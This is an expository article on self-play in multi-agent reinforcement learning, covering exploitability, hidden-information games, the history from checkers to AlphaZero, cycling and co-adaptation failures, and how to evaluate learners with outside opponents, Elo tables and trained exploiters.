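# Self-play in multi-agent reinforcement learning: training against copies of oneself, choosing other opponents, and playing with hidden information

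## What self-play is, and two meanings of "perfect information"

Self-play trains a computer program to play a game by having it play against copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. In a board game the reward usually comes only at the end, as plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. The opponent may be the current version of the program or one saved earlier in training. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) names Go, chess, poker and video games as fields in which self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise.

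The usual goal of self-play is a program that plays well against opponents it has never met, such as a human champion, a rival program, or someone who has studied its games for weaknesses. Most problems with self-play arise because the program trains against copies of itself but has to perform against these other opponents.

### What counts as a good player

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training changes the policy. A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in chess or two-player poker. A *best response* to an opponent's policy is a policy that scores highest against it. When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair forms a *Nash equilibrium*, and neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

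How good is a policy, then? The question has no answer until someone names the opponent. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that a learner can maximise its expected result directly only against a particular opponent, or against a known mix of opponents. For a player meant to face strangers, finding that mix may be too expensive, and there may be no such mix to find. The usual way out is to ask about the worst case instead. *Exploitability* measures how much a best-responding opponent would win against the policy, averaged over both seats:

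$$\operatorname{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the policy's play in the first and second seats, and $J$ is the first player's average result. The primes mark the opponent, who may choose any policy. The first term is what a best responder wins from the first seat. The second is $\pi_1$'s result against a best responder in the second seat. It is subtracted because the game is zero-sum, so the responder's winnings are the negative of $\pi_1$'s result. Exploitability is therefore a best responder's average winnings over the two seats. Averaging also cancels any built-in advantage of moving first. If the first seat is worth 0.1 points under perfect play, a best responder to an equilibrium policy wins 0.1 in the first seat and loses 0.1 in the second, so the policy's exploitability is zero.

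Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth one point and a loss minus one. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper, so its exploitability is 1, the maximum. If a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 points a round. Only a player who picks each option a third of the time has exploitability zero. Yet this player and the always-rock player both average zero points against copies of themselves, so those scores don't distinguish them.

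If a player has zero exploitability and takes each seat half the time, no opponent can do better than tie on average. Rudolph and colleagues add that in complex games, even low but nonzero exploitability tends to go with reliable wins in practice. The zero-exploitability guarantee covers only games between two players with opposed interests, and it protects a player from losing on average without ensuring that they win as much as possible. For example, the perfect rock-paper-scissors player only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

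### What the rules hide

A game has *perfect information* when the players move one at a time and each of them sees the full state and every past move. Chess and Go have perfect information. Backgammon does too, even though it involves chance, because both players see the dice. Games without this property have *imperfect information*, also called *hidden information*. Poker is the standard example, since each player holds private cards. In games with *fog of war*, which include many strategy video games and a variant of chess, a player sees only the part of the map or board within reach of their own pieces.

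Rudolph and colleagues also count games in which both players act at once as imperfect-information games. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, is effectively the same game if one player chooses first and writes the choice on a folded slip of paper, and the other then chooses without looking. The first player's choice is then a hidden fact. Game theorists call the set of states that a player cannot tell apart an *information set*. The second player's information set in rock-paper-scissors holds three states, one for each choice the first player could have made, whereas every information set in chess holds a single position.

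This difference determines whether a player ever needs to randomise. In a finite game of perfect information, someone with unlimited time could work backwards from the end. In a position where every legal move finishes the game, the player to move picks the best result, which becomes the position's value. One move earlier, each available move leads to a position whose value is already known, so the player again picks the best. Repeating this back to the opening gives every position a value and a move that secures it. If there are dice, the calculation averages over the rolls. The chosen move needs no randomness because its value already assumes the opponent's strongest reply, so the player could announce it in advance without doing worse. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Nobody can carry out the full calculation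 for chess, so programs learn or search instead.

Working backwards from the end of a game fails when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors with the first move on a folded slip, the second player wants paper if the slip conceals rock and scissors if it conceals paper. The value of each choice depends on how likely each state is, and the other player's policy, not the rules, determines that. An opponent who notices a fixed choice can also exploit it, so the equilibrium is a *mixed strategy*, one that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Poker players bluff for the same reason. If a player bets only with strong cards, opponents know to fold, and if the player bets with everything, they know to call. An equilibrium player bluffs at a rate that leaves the opponent no profitable response. Some games with hidden moves don't require randomness. In the prisoner's dilemma,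 where two suspects choose separately whether to confess, confessing brings a shorter sentence whatever the other does.

### What the learner knows about its opponent

In game theory, "perfect information" is a property of a game's rules. Someone might also say that a program in self-play has perfect information about its opponent, because the opponent is itself. That is a separate fact about who the opponent is, which can hold with or without perfect information in the first sense, and *knowing the opponent* is a better name for it.

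In self-play, the learner has information about its opponent's policy, though seldom in explicit form. It isn't given a description of that policy, but every training game is a sample of it, so the learner's estimates of what will happen next are estimates of what it would itself do next. In poker against a copy, the cards stay hidden, but after millions of hands the learner has adapted to the hands with which this particular opponent makes a large bet. If a stranger makes the same bet with different hands, the learner's response may be wrong. In chess, a stranger has nothing to conceal but can steer the game into positions that the copies never reached, where the learner has had no practice.

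An equilibrium policy would not need this knowledge, because no opponent could push its average result below what the game guarantees. A learner short of equilibrium may rely on it heavily, and its training games will not reveal this, because its opponent there is always a copy of itself. Low exploitability means that a change of opponent can do only limited damage, but self-play does not automatically produce it. According to *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), self-play is still known for overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting how to beat past versions.

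### From checkers to AlphaZero

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program for the IBM 704 computer that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of the piece count and 16 other features. Early attempts to have one learner play both sides went badly, so Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to get it unstuck. Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games. By the end its play was described as "better-than-average", although it still could not win a basic ending with two kings against one. Alpha's look-ahead used a very simple model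 of the opponent, predicting the other side's replies with Alpha's own scoring formula. This was a fair assumption against Beta, whose formula was an earlier version of Alpha's, but only a guess against a human.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reported a far stronger result in backgammon. A single neural network scored the legal moves for both sides, and the program played the best one. After each move, training adjusted the network's estimate for one position towards its estimate for the next, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The network began with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. After 200,000 games, with only the raw board as input, it matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program trained on expert games. Later versions also used Neurogammon's handmade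 features, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. Tesauro credited part of this success to the dice, which lead to varied positions. He warned that in a game without dice, a self-taught program might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy" that looks sound against itself.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought such play was at least ten years away. That version had started from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and the rules. Before each move, its search used the network to simulate continuations, then turned the number of visits to each move into a probability.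 The search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so the network was trained to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After about three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to 0. Scientific American wrote that it could soon anticipate its own moves, which is literally how the search worked, since one network supplied the moves for both colours.

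AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best version so far, and a new version had to win more than 55 per cent of a 400-game test match to replace it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) dropped that test. Its program, AlphaZero, always played against its latest version, and the same method learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In 100-game matches it beat the chess engine Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi engine Elmo with 90 wins to 8. These are strong results against opponents it had not trained against, but they come from games whose rules hide nothing from the players. The AlphaGo Zero team called its approach "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", a description that also fits checkers and backgammon.

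### Why copies make attractive opponents

One reason to train against copies is that this needs no human teacher. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, observe that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. It can also mislead. For about 30 years, backgammon experts played certain opening rolls in a way that TD-Gammon's analysis later rated as inferior, and tournament players then switched. For comparison, the AlphaGo Zero team trained an identical network to imitate expert moves. This network was better at predicting what human professionals would play, but within 24 hours the self-taught program was beating it. Self-play does need an exact simulation that takes little compute, which is possible for a board game but, as Tesauro noted, not for a financial market.

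A copy is also about as strong as the learner at every stage. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, a 2017 account of simulated robots that learned to wrestle and tackle, credits self-play with keeping the environment "always the right difficulty for an AI to improve". A beginner who plays only a grandmaster loses every game and learns almost nothing about which moves were better. Two beginners each win about half the time, so the results help show which moves work from the start. An equally strong opponent can still lack variety in how it plays.

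Finally, the network learns from both sides of every game. AlphaGo Zero stored each position with the final result from the perspective of the player to move, so a 200-move game gave the network about 100 examples as Black and 100 as White. Against an outside engine, only half the moves would have been its own. The Black and White examples are not independent, though, because the same policy played both sides. If it never tries some opening as Black, it never learns how to answer that opening as White. Silver and colleagues added random noise to AlphaGo Zero's search partly to guard against this, so that any move might be tried, though the search could still reject it.

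## Running plain self-play, and how a learner comes to exploit itself

Plain self-play, in which the current copy is the only opponent, runs a short loop thousands or millions of times. In its common form the loop has five steps:

1. Put the current network in both seats. Whenever a player has to act, the network turns what that player can see into a probability for each action, and the program draws one at random.
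2. Play a batch of games this way and store every decision: what the player saw, which action the program drew, how probable it was, and any reward that followed.
3. Estimate each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the game went after it than the program had expected.
4. Adjust the network so that actions with positive advantages become more likely and actions with negative ones less likely.
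5. Discard the games, copy the adjusted network into both seats and start again.

The third step needs a *critic*, a network that estimates the result to expect from a given situation. A common way to turn its estimates into advantages is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}$$

Here $V$ is the critic's estimate, $r_t$ is the reward after action $t$, and $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the situations at this decision and at the same player's next one. The surprise $\delta_t$ is about 0.3 if the critic's estimate is 0.2 now and 0.5 at the next decision, with no reward in between. The advantage $\hat A_t$ adds up this surprise and the later ones. $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, typically 0.99 and 0.95, make later surprises count for less, because later actions probably caused them.

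The fourth step often uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far one batch can move the policy. At its usual setting, the training objective gives no further reward for raising a good action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. Programs with search, such as AlphaZero, train the network to match the search's choices instead, but the loop is otherwise similar. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a run in which, every 1,000 training steps, the program replaced the network that generated the games. It drew its training positions from the latest million, so the learner could train on games by several recent copies.

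### What one update improves

$J(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average result of policy $\pi$ against policy $\sigma$ when each plays both seats equally often. An update treats the copy in the stored games as a fixed opponent and aims to produce a new policy with $J(\pi_{\text{new}},\pi_{\text{old}})>0$. The new policy's results against other opponents don't affect the update. The new policy then plays both seats, and the score returns to zero because $J(\pi,\pi)=0$ for every policy, good or bad.

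The critic has the same limitation, because it learns the expected outcome of each position against the copy. Suppose a chess policy leaves a knight undefended, and the copy seldom takes it. The critic will rate the position as safe, and if leaving the knight there gains a little time elsewhere, the move will get a positive advantage. Training then makes the blunder more frequent, unless the copy takes the knight often enough for the loss to show up in the data.

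*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game *transitive* if every policy has a single rating $f$ and the result of any match is the difference between two ratings, $f(v)-f(w)$. In such a game, a policy that beats its predecessor has a higher rating, so it does better against everyone. In a *cyclic* game, wins against some policies always come with equal losses against others. The paper proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is a sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Plain self-play makes steady progress on the transitive part, but on the cyclic part it can keep beating its latest copy without improving overall.

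### Rock-paper-scissors, update by update

Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic, and small enough to follow by hand. The policy from the previous section plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Against it, rock averages 0, paper +0.25 and scissors −0.25, so an update should favour paper.

A standard rule, the *multiplicative weights update*, multiplies each probability by $e$ raised to the power of the step size times that action's payoff, then rescales the results to sum to 1. It is an idealised policy gradient that uses exact payoffs instead of estimates from sampled games. With a step size of 1, the three probabilities become $0.5\times e^{0}=0.5$, $0.25\times e^{0.25}\approx0.321$ and $0.25\times e^{-0.25}\approx0.195$. Dividing by their sum, 1.016, gives about 49% rock, 32% paper and 19% scissors.

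The update did what it was meant to do, since the new policy beats the old one by about 0.03 points a round. But exploitability, the average winnings of a best-responding opponent, has risen from 0.25 to 0.30, because an opponent who always plays paper now meets fewer scissors. Repeating the same rule gives:

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Score against itself | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
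| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 49% | 32% | 19% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 32% | 53% | 15% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 13% | 61% | 26% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 9% | 20% | 71% | 0 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 45% | 3% | 52% | 0 | 0.49 |
| 14 | 87% | 6.5% | 6.6% | 0 | 0.80 |

The most likely move changes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. After 14 updates, paper and scissors are again about equally likely, but rock is much more likely than at the start. Each policy beats the one just before it, but the policy after eight updates loses to the starting policy by 0.13 points a round.

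The outward drift does not depend on the particular starting point. The three payoffs always sum to zero, so multiplying the probabilities by their exponentials leaves the product of the three numbers unchanged. Rescaling then divides each number by their sum. That sum is greater than 1 unless the policy is already at equilibrium, because the policy's average payoff against itself is zero and the exponential function curves upwards. So each update shrinks the product of the probabilities. The product is largest, 1/27, when each option has probability 1/3, and it is close to zero when some option has almost vanished. In the table it falls from 0.031 to 0.004. A smaller step size slows the spiral but cannot reverse it.

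Exploitability goes up and down during the run. At the third update it is lower than at the start, so someone who stopped there might think the run was converging. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), earlier work had proved that multiplicative weights in zero-sum games drift to the edge of the set of possible policies and fluctuate there, even when the equilibrium uses every action. Learners that see only sampled play have a similar problem. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that they spend most of their time near deterministic strategies, which are the easiest to exploit in rock-paper-scissors. Rudolph and colleagues describe cycling, divergence or chaos as the general behaviour of unmodified policy gradients in games with hidden information, though their well-tuned versions, which penalise policies for becoming too predictable, did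 well. In some games plain self-play does not cycle.

### Cycling and forgetting

Cycling shows up when the saved checkpoints of one run play each other. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) trained a PPO learner on ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, with memory of the last three rounds. They saved a checkpoint after each of 100 updates and played every pair against each other 30 times. If training made steady progress, each checkpoint would beat all the earlier ones and lose to all the later ones. Under plain self-play, each checkpoint beat the one just before it, but its wins and losses alternated against older ones, and no checkpoint stood out as the best. Thirty games per pair is a noisy measure, and the results come from a single run, which the researchers describe as typical, but the pattern matches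 the arithmetic.

Forgetting can also make a learner lose to an old checkpoint, but for a different reason. In a cycle, the rules of the game force the loss, since a player who switches from paper to scissors to beat paper must now lose to rock. Forgetting is a failure of the network, since one policy could beat both the old opponent and the new one. The learner may once have had the skill to beat the old opponent, but its recent games no longer require that skill, and it decays as new updates reuse the same weights for other purposes. This could happen even in a perfectly transitive game.

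Forgetting and cycling can reinforce each other. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) describes how forgetting can make a run cycle: once the learner has lost its answer to an old strategy, that strategy works again, the copy rediscovers it, and both sides relearn what they once knew. To tell forgetting from cycling, one can check whether a single policy can beat both the old opponent and the new one. If it can, the game did not force the learner to lose its earlier skill.

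A run can also stall without an obvious loop. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton project, drew opponents from saved checkpoints with a strong preference for recent ones. Progress tended to level off after about 3 million steps of self-play. The project attributes this to too much practice against the newest opponents, and possibly to overfitting to a narrow style of play, so it then widened the mix of opponents.

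Forgetting sometimes does little harm. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared plain self-play with training against earlier checkpoints in the card game Big 2. Plain self-play did better by one to three percentage points on each of three win rates. The paper attributes this to the current copy giving a sharper learning signal within a small training budget, and adds that older opponents might help in longer runs.

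### Positions that copies never reach

Even when nothing is hidden, a learner can be weak in positions that its training games never reached. AlphaZero's training games, for example, all began from the opening position. In the chess run described above, the program chose moves at random, in proportion to their search visits, for only the first 30 plies (a ply is one move by one player). After that, it always played the most-visited move. In 80% of the games, it also let a side resign once its expected score fell to 5% or less. Positions that the network evaluated as lost therefore appeared less often in training, whether or not they were really lost.

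Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, counted how many different positions AlphaZero visited at each depth of the game in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. In Connect Four, the count began to fall sharply at the tenth move, when the program stopped drawing moves at random. Their alternative, Go-Exploit, kept an archive of positions from earlier games and searches and started many of its games from them. It visited more distinct positions overall, especially late in the game.

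They then tested the networks' predictions on ordinary games that began from the opening. AlphaZero's average squared error was 0.196 in Connect Four, compared with 0.151 to 0.170 for four versions of Go-Exploit, and 0.293 in Go, compared with 0.214 to 0.241. In direct matches at the end of training, the Go-Exploit versions scored between 59% and 67% against AlphaZero. Some of this gain comes from the number of games played. Games that start halfway through are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many for the same amount of training, and each finished game gives the critic a fresh result to learn from. The matches are also stronger evidence of faster learning than of a higher peak strength, because in Go both programs ended with similar win rates against a separate search program. Still, the results fit the view that training on a narrow range of positions makes AlphaZero's estimates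 worse.

Self-play systems now commonly vary their starting positions. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) notes that KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, starts some games after several moves drawn from its own policy and others from altered positions taken from past games. The system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) starts half its games after up to eight random plies and the other half from archived positions, where it tries a plausible move that was not played in the original game.

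The symptom is a critic that gives confident but wrong evaluations of positions from other people's games. A program with this weakness may seem very strong until an unfamiliar opponent plays unusual moves, as happened when a strong amateur learned to beat superhuman Go programs.

### Two networks that adapt to each other

Many systems described as self-play train two separate networks at the same time, one for each seat. The networks can then settle into habits that work only when they play each other. Unlike cycling, this *co-adaptation* can persist without either network's play changing, so the pair may look stable. A single network in both seats can adapt to its own habits in much the same way, but two networks can also develop different roles.

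Swapping partners can reveal co-adaptation. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) repeated the same training several times, changing only the random seed, then paired the first player from one run with the second player from another. In Laser Tag, where players in a maze score by hitting each other with beams, the reward fell by 34.2%, 62.5% and 71.7% on three maps of increasing size. On the smallest map, pairs who had trained together earned 30.4 points on average, while pairs from different runs earned 20.0. These figures add both players' points, and players lose no points when hit, so they measure how well two policies work together, not which is stronger. The reward fell by 2.2% or less in two other games, Gathering, where players collect apples, and Pathfind, where they walk to a destination. Lanctot and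 colleagues suggest that these games require no coordination, so each player's skill carries over to any partner.

In a competitive game, co-adaptation can leave a learner worse than an untrained one. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) uses a game on a 10×10 board in which two players, Pink and Green, move at the same time and paint the squares they stand on. A player can also spend a turn locking a square so that the opponent can't repaint it. Whoever holds more squares after 250 steps wins. Both players see the whole board, and each has its own PPO network. The two networks were trained together.

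The first version won only 26.8% of its games against a player who moved at random, even after 84,000 games. Singh traced this to ordinary programming mistakes, such as a bonus for locked squares that far outweighed every other reward. With those corrected, Pink won 73.5% of its games against the random player after 8,000 training games. After 12,000 it won only 21.6%, well below the 50% that a second random player would win. Pink's win rate against Green stayed near 50% throughout this decline.

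Singh explains the collapse as two policies specialising against each other until they reached a Nash equilibrium. The specialisation is plausible, but the end state can't be an equilibrium of the game as scored by wins and losses, because an equilibrium policy would not lose on average to a random player. Training also rewarded each player for locking squares without penalising the opponent, so the learners were not playing a strictly zero-sum game. The collapse comes from one run in one game, so it is a clear example of the failure but poor evidence of how common it is.

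A high training score can also be misleading. In another single run, Singh removed the step that puts all the network's inputs on a similar scale. By game 8,400 the learner was winning 97 to 100% of its recent training games, but at the end it won only 12.6% of its games against the random player. It had only learned to beat one particular opponent.

Replacing Green with the random player in a fifth of the training games gave a better result, averaging 77.1% against the random player over ten runs, with individual runs between 55.7% and 93.9%. But the random player was then part of the training, so playing against it no longer tested how Pink would do against an opponent it had not trained with.

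### When practice transfers and when it doesn't

Co-adaptation does the most harm where the best move depends heavily on what the opponent does. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two team games in Minecraft that differ in this respect. Its player, TactiCrafter, uses a large language model with fixed weights to write tactics and code for two characters. It learns by revising written notes after each two-minute game, one set about how the game world works and another about what the opponent is doing.

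In Mushroom War, each team mostly tends its own plot, clearing slime so that mushrooms grow back and then harvesting them. In Dash & Dine, both teams prepare food from crops on the same farms. Each team may hand in only three kinds of food, and either can destroy crops the other needs. TactiCrafter played 20 games in a row against an identical copy of itself, and the researchers repeated this three times. Every five games, they saved one copy's notes and tested that copy against scripted opponents.

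In Mushroom War, the average margin against the scripted opponents improved from −8 points to −1.8 after 15 games of self-play. In Dash & Dine, the margin fell from 3 points to −5.2 after 20 games. Schipper and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the opponent matters in each game. Working faster on one's own plot helps against any opponent, but a menu chosen to counter the copy's habits may be wrong against a team that pursues different crops. This difference resembles the one between Gathering and Laser Tag.

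A second experiment supports this only in part. TactiCrafter played five games against one scripted opponent, then a sixth against either the same opponent or a different one. In Dash & Dine its win rate was 60% against the familiar opponent and 44% against a new one, while in Mushroom War it was 33% in both cases, which fits the explanation. The score margins fit it less well, because facing a new opponent lowered them by nearly as much in Mushroom War (about 4.0 points) as in Dash & Dine (about 4.8). The self-play experiment also had only three repetitions, and scores varied widely from game to game, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.

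Ananda Kumar (2026) found in *Alpha-Kitten* that card-playing agents trained mostly against snapshots of themselves did well against other trained agents but worse against outside players.

Schipper and colleagues propose, but do not test, having TactiCrafter erase its notes on the opponent before facing a new one while keeping its notes on the world. This is possible because it stores the two in separate text files. A neural network trained by self-play holds both kinds of knowledge in the same weights, so nobody can simply delete what it has learned about its copy.

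## Testing whether the learner is strong or only good against its copies

Self-play scores can't show whether a learner is strong, because every policy averages zero against itself. Testing requires other opponents. The easiest test is to play the learner against a few programs that never change. The most conclusive is to calculate its best possible opponent exactly, which takes seconds in a small game but is infeasible in a large one.

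### Games against fixed outside players

The tester picks several programs that had no part in training, preferably with different strengths and styles. At regular intervals, a frozen checkpoint of the learner plays them from the same set of openings, once from each side. A falling score may mean that the learner is good only against its copies. In *Territory Paint Wars*, for example, Singh's player began losing to an opponent that moved at random while it was still level with its training partner.

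Small changes in the score are often noise. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* tested three late checkpoints against the chess engine Stockfish 13, with 100 games per test. When the program ran 64 searches per move, its score rose from 31% to 33%. When it ran 400, against a stronger setting of Stockfish, its score fell from 51.5% to 44%. The standard error of each score is about four percentage points, so neither change is good evidence of a trend. Yu (2026), in *PokaiTrainer*, trained a program for competitive Pokémon and gives a 95% margin of error of about six points for 256 games and three for 1,024. Results against humans also vary. In one run on a public website, Yu's program won 52 of its first 81 matches but only 28 of the next 61, and Yu could find no cause except chance.

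Even a precise score can overstate the learner's strength. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fixed opponents can reward brittle players that have found one opponent's particular flaws. Yu saw scores against a fixed older program inflate as later versions learned to exploit it.

A very strong outside opponent can also fail to expose a learner's weakness. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained a policy for Leduc poker, a miniature six-card game, and played it against a nearly perfect equilibrium player. Equilibrium play doesn't target an opponent's mistakes, so the equilibrium player won 0.72 points a game, about 30% of what a best responder would have won.

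### A table of results among checkpoints and runs

The tester can also play every saved checkpoint against every other and arrange the results in a table by age, as Hernandez and colleagues did for rock-paper-scissors. If a later checkpoint loses to an older one, that suggests forgetting or a loop. In the badminton project *ShuttleArena*, later checkpoints usually won, and the project attributes the exceptions to differences in tactical style.

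Checkpoints from one run share a history, so the table should also include separately trained runs. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) does this for chess and Go programs by training each program five times with different random seeds and entering every checkpoint from every seed in a single tournament. It is worrying if a learner does well against checkpoints from its own run but much worse against the others, like the Laser Tag players whose rewards collapsed when Lanctot and colleagues swapped their partners. More varied training may help. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), a set of Pokémon experiments, results among separately trained players became more consistent with a single ranking as the number of teams used in training rose from 1 to 30.

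The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of players, so 100 checkpoints make 4,950 pairings. One way to limit the number of games is to fix how many each checkpoint plays. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), where simulated robots play tag, each checkpoint plays 4,096 games spread evenly over all earlier ones, so a checkpoint with 64 predecessors meets each of them only 64 times. The main limitation, which more games would not remove, is that runs of the same method can share a blind spot that no player in the table will exploit.

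### Why Elo can rise while exploitability does not fall

Researchers often condense such a table into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess that gives each player a single number $R$. The expected score of player A against player B, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A 50-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 57%, and a 100-point lead to about 64%. Ratings can be updated after each game or fitted to the whole table at once.

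Suppose three checkpoints of one run produce these invented results, where each entry is the row player's score against the column player:

| | vs Early | vs Middle | vs Late | Elo | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | – | 36% | 24% | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 64% | – | 36% | 100 | 1 |
| Late | 76% | 64% | – | 200 | 1 |

The ratings fit the results almost perfectly and rise by 100 points from each checkpoint to the next. But suppose all three checkpoints share a weakness that none of them exploits, and another opponent exploits it to win every game from either side. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, each checkpoint has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. The Elo ratings don't reflect this weakness because they depend only on the games in the table. Exploitability depends on the strongest possible opponent against each checkpoint, which training never produced.

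Loops cause a different problem. If Early instead beat Late 64% of the time, each player would have one win and one loss by the same margin, and all three would get the same rating. A single number per player can't represent a loop, as *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) notes. But rating each new checkpoint only against its predecessor would show a gain of 100 points at every step, however many times training went around the loop. Yu found that chained comparisons of this kind tend to give estimates that are too high.

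Adding a second copy of Early to the looped table and fitting the ratings again puts Middle about 49 points above Late, even though Late still beats Middle 64% of the time. No one's play has changed, but Middle has an extra opponent it beats and Late has an extra one it loses to. In the experiments in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the ratings of fixed players could also shift significantly when other players joined or left the tournament.

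In the robot tag project, a flat Elo curve means that later checkpoints are not uniformly stronger than earlier ones, but their behaviour may still be changing.

### Training an exploiter against the frozen policy

To find an opponent that the table lacks, the tester freezes the policy and trains a new learner, an *exploiter*, to beat it. The frozen policy doesn't change, so this is an ordinary single-player learning problem, and standard methods such as PPO apply. Ideally, the tester trains one exploiter for each seat and repeats with several seeds. An exploiter score well above 50%, averaged over the seats, is worrying. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PPO exploiters until they stopped improving, and they beat the policies of every method in the comparison.

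*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that an exploiter can need less than 3% as much training as the agent it attacks. The exploiters trained for 20 million timesteps each against simulated robots that had trained by self-play for at least 680 million. Training one exploiter took about eight hours on four processor cores. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. As the blocker, the exploiter won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It fell to the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner usually lost its balance without being touched.

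Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone did not explain the exploiter's wins. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the exploiter 99% of the time, but did worse than the sighted runner against a normal blocker. Which runner is better therefore depends on the opponent, even in a game that looks like a simple test of skill.

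The attack worked poorly in sumo wrestling between four-legged robots, where the exploiter had fewer joints it could use to confuse its victim. Retraining the runner against the exploiter cut the exploiter's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new exploiter then won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the runner.

Timbers and colleagues turned the idea into a general test by combining learning with search. Their exploiter uses the frozen policy's move probabilities to estimate which hidden cards its opponent holds. It beat a strong Go program of their own by steering games to positions where the program wrongly predicted a win and passed. The program lost because the automatic scoring counted stones that human players would have removed as dead. An exploit that works under the program's rules can therefore matter little in play against people. Later researchers trained exploiters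 that beat KataGo, a much stronger Go program.

An exploiter can reveal differences that ordinary matches miss. Yu's Pokémon program chooses its moves by calculating an approximate equilibrium for each decision. Yu replaced this calculation with a common search rule that doesn't aim for equilibrium. The altered version won 51.7% of 2,048 games against the original, and it won 85.5% of games against a simple fixed program, compared with the original's 78.5%. Both versions then played an opponent that knew their exact move probabilities and the hidden information, and chose its best reply at each decision. This opponent won 83.6% of games against the altered version and 49.6% against the original.

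This opponent has more information than a real one could, but it plans only one decision at a time, so its scores are not a strict upper or lower bound on exploitability. The 34-point gap is still far too large to be noise over 256 games per version. The original was also safe against this opponent only when it sampled moves from its calculated probabilities. When it always played its most probable move, the opponent won 77.7% of games.

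### What a failed exploiter proves

Let $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ be the exploiters trained for the first and second seats against the frozen policy $\pi$. Their average winnings can't exceed the policy's exploitability:

$$\frac{J(\beta_1,\pi_2)-J(\pi_1,\beta_2)}{2}\le\operatorname{expl}(\pi)$$

The right-hand side uses the best possible opponent, and a trained exploiter can do no better than that opponent. If the exploiter wins, the policy's exploitability is at least the exploiter's margin of victory. If it loses, the left-hand side is negative, and the inequality adds no information because exploitability is always at least zero.

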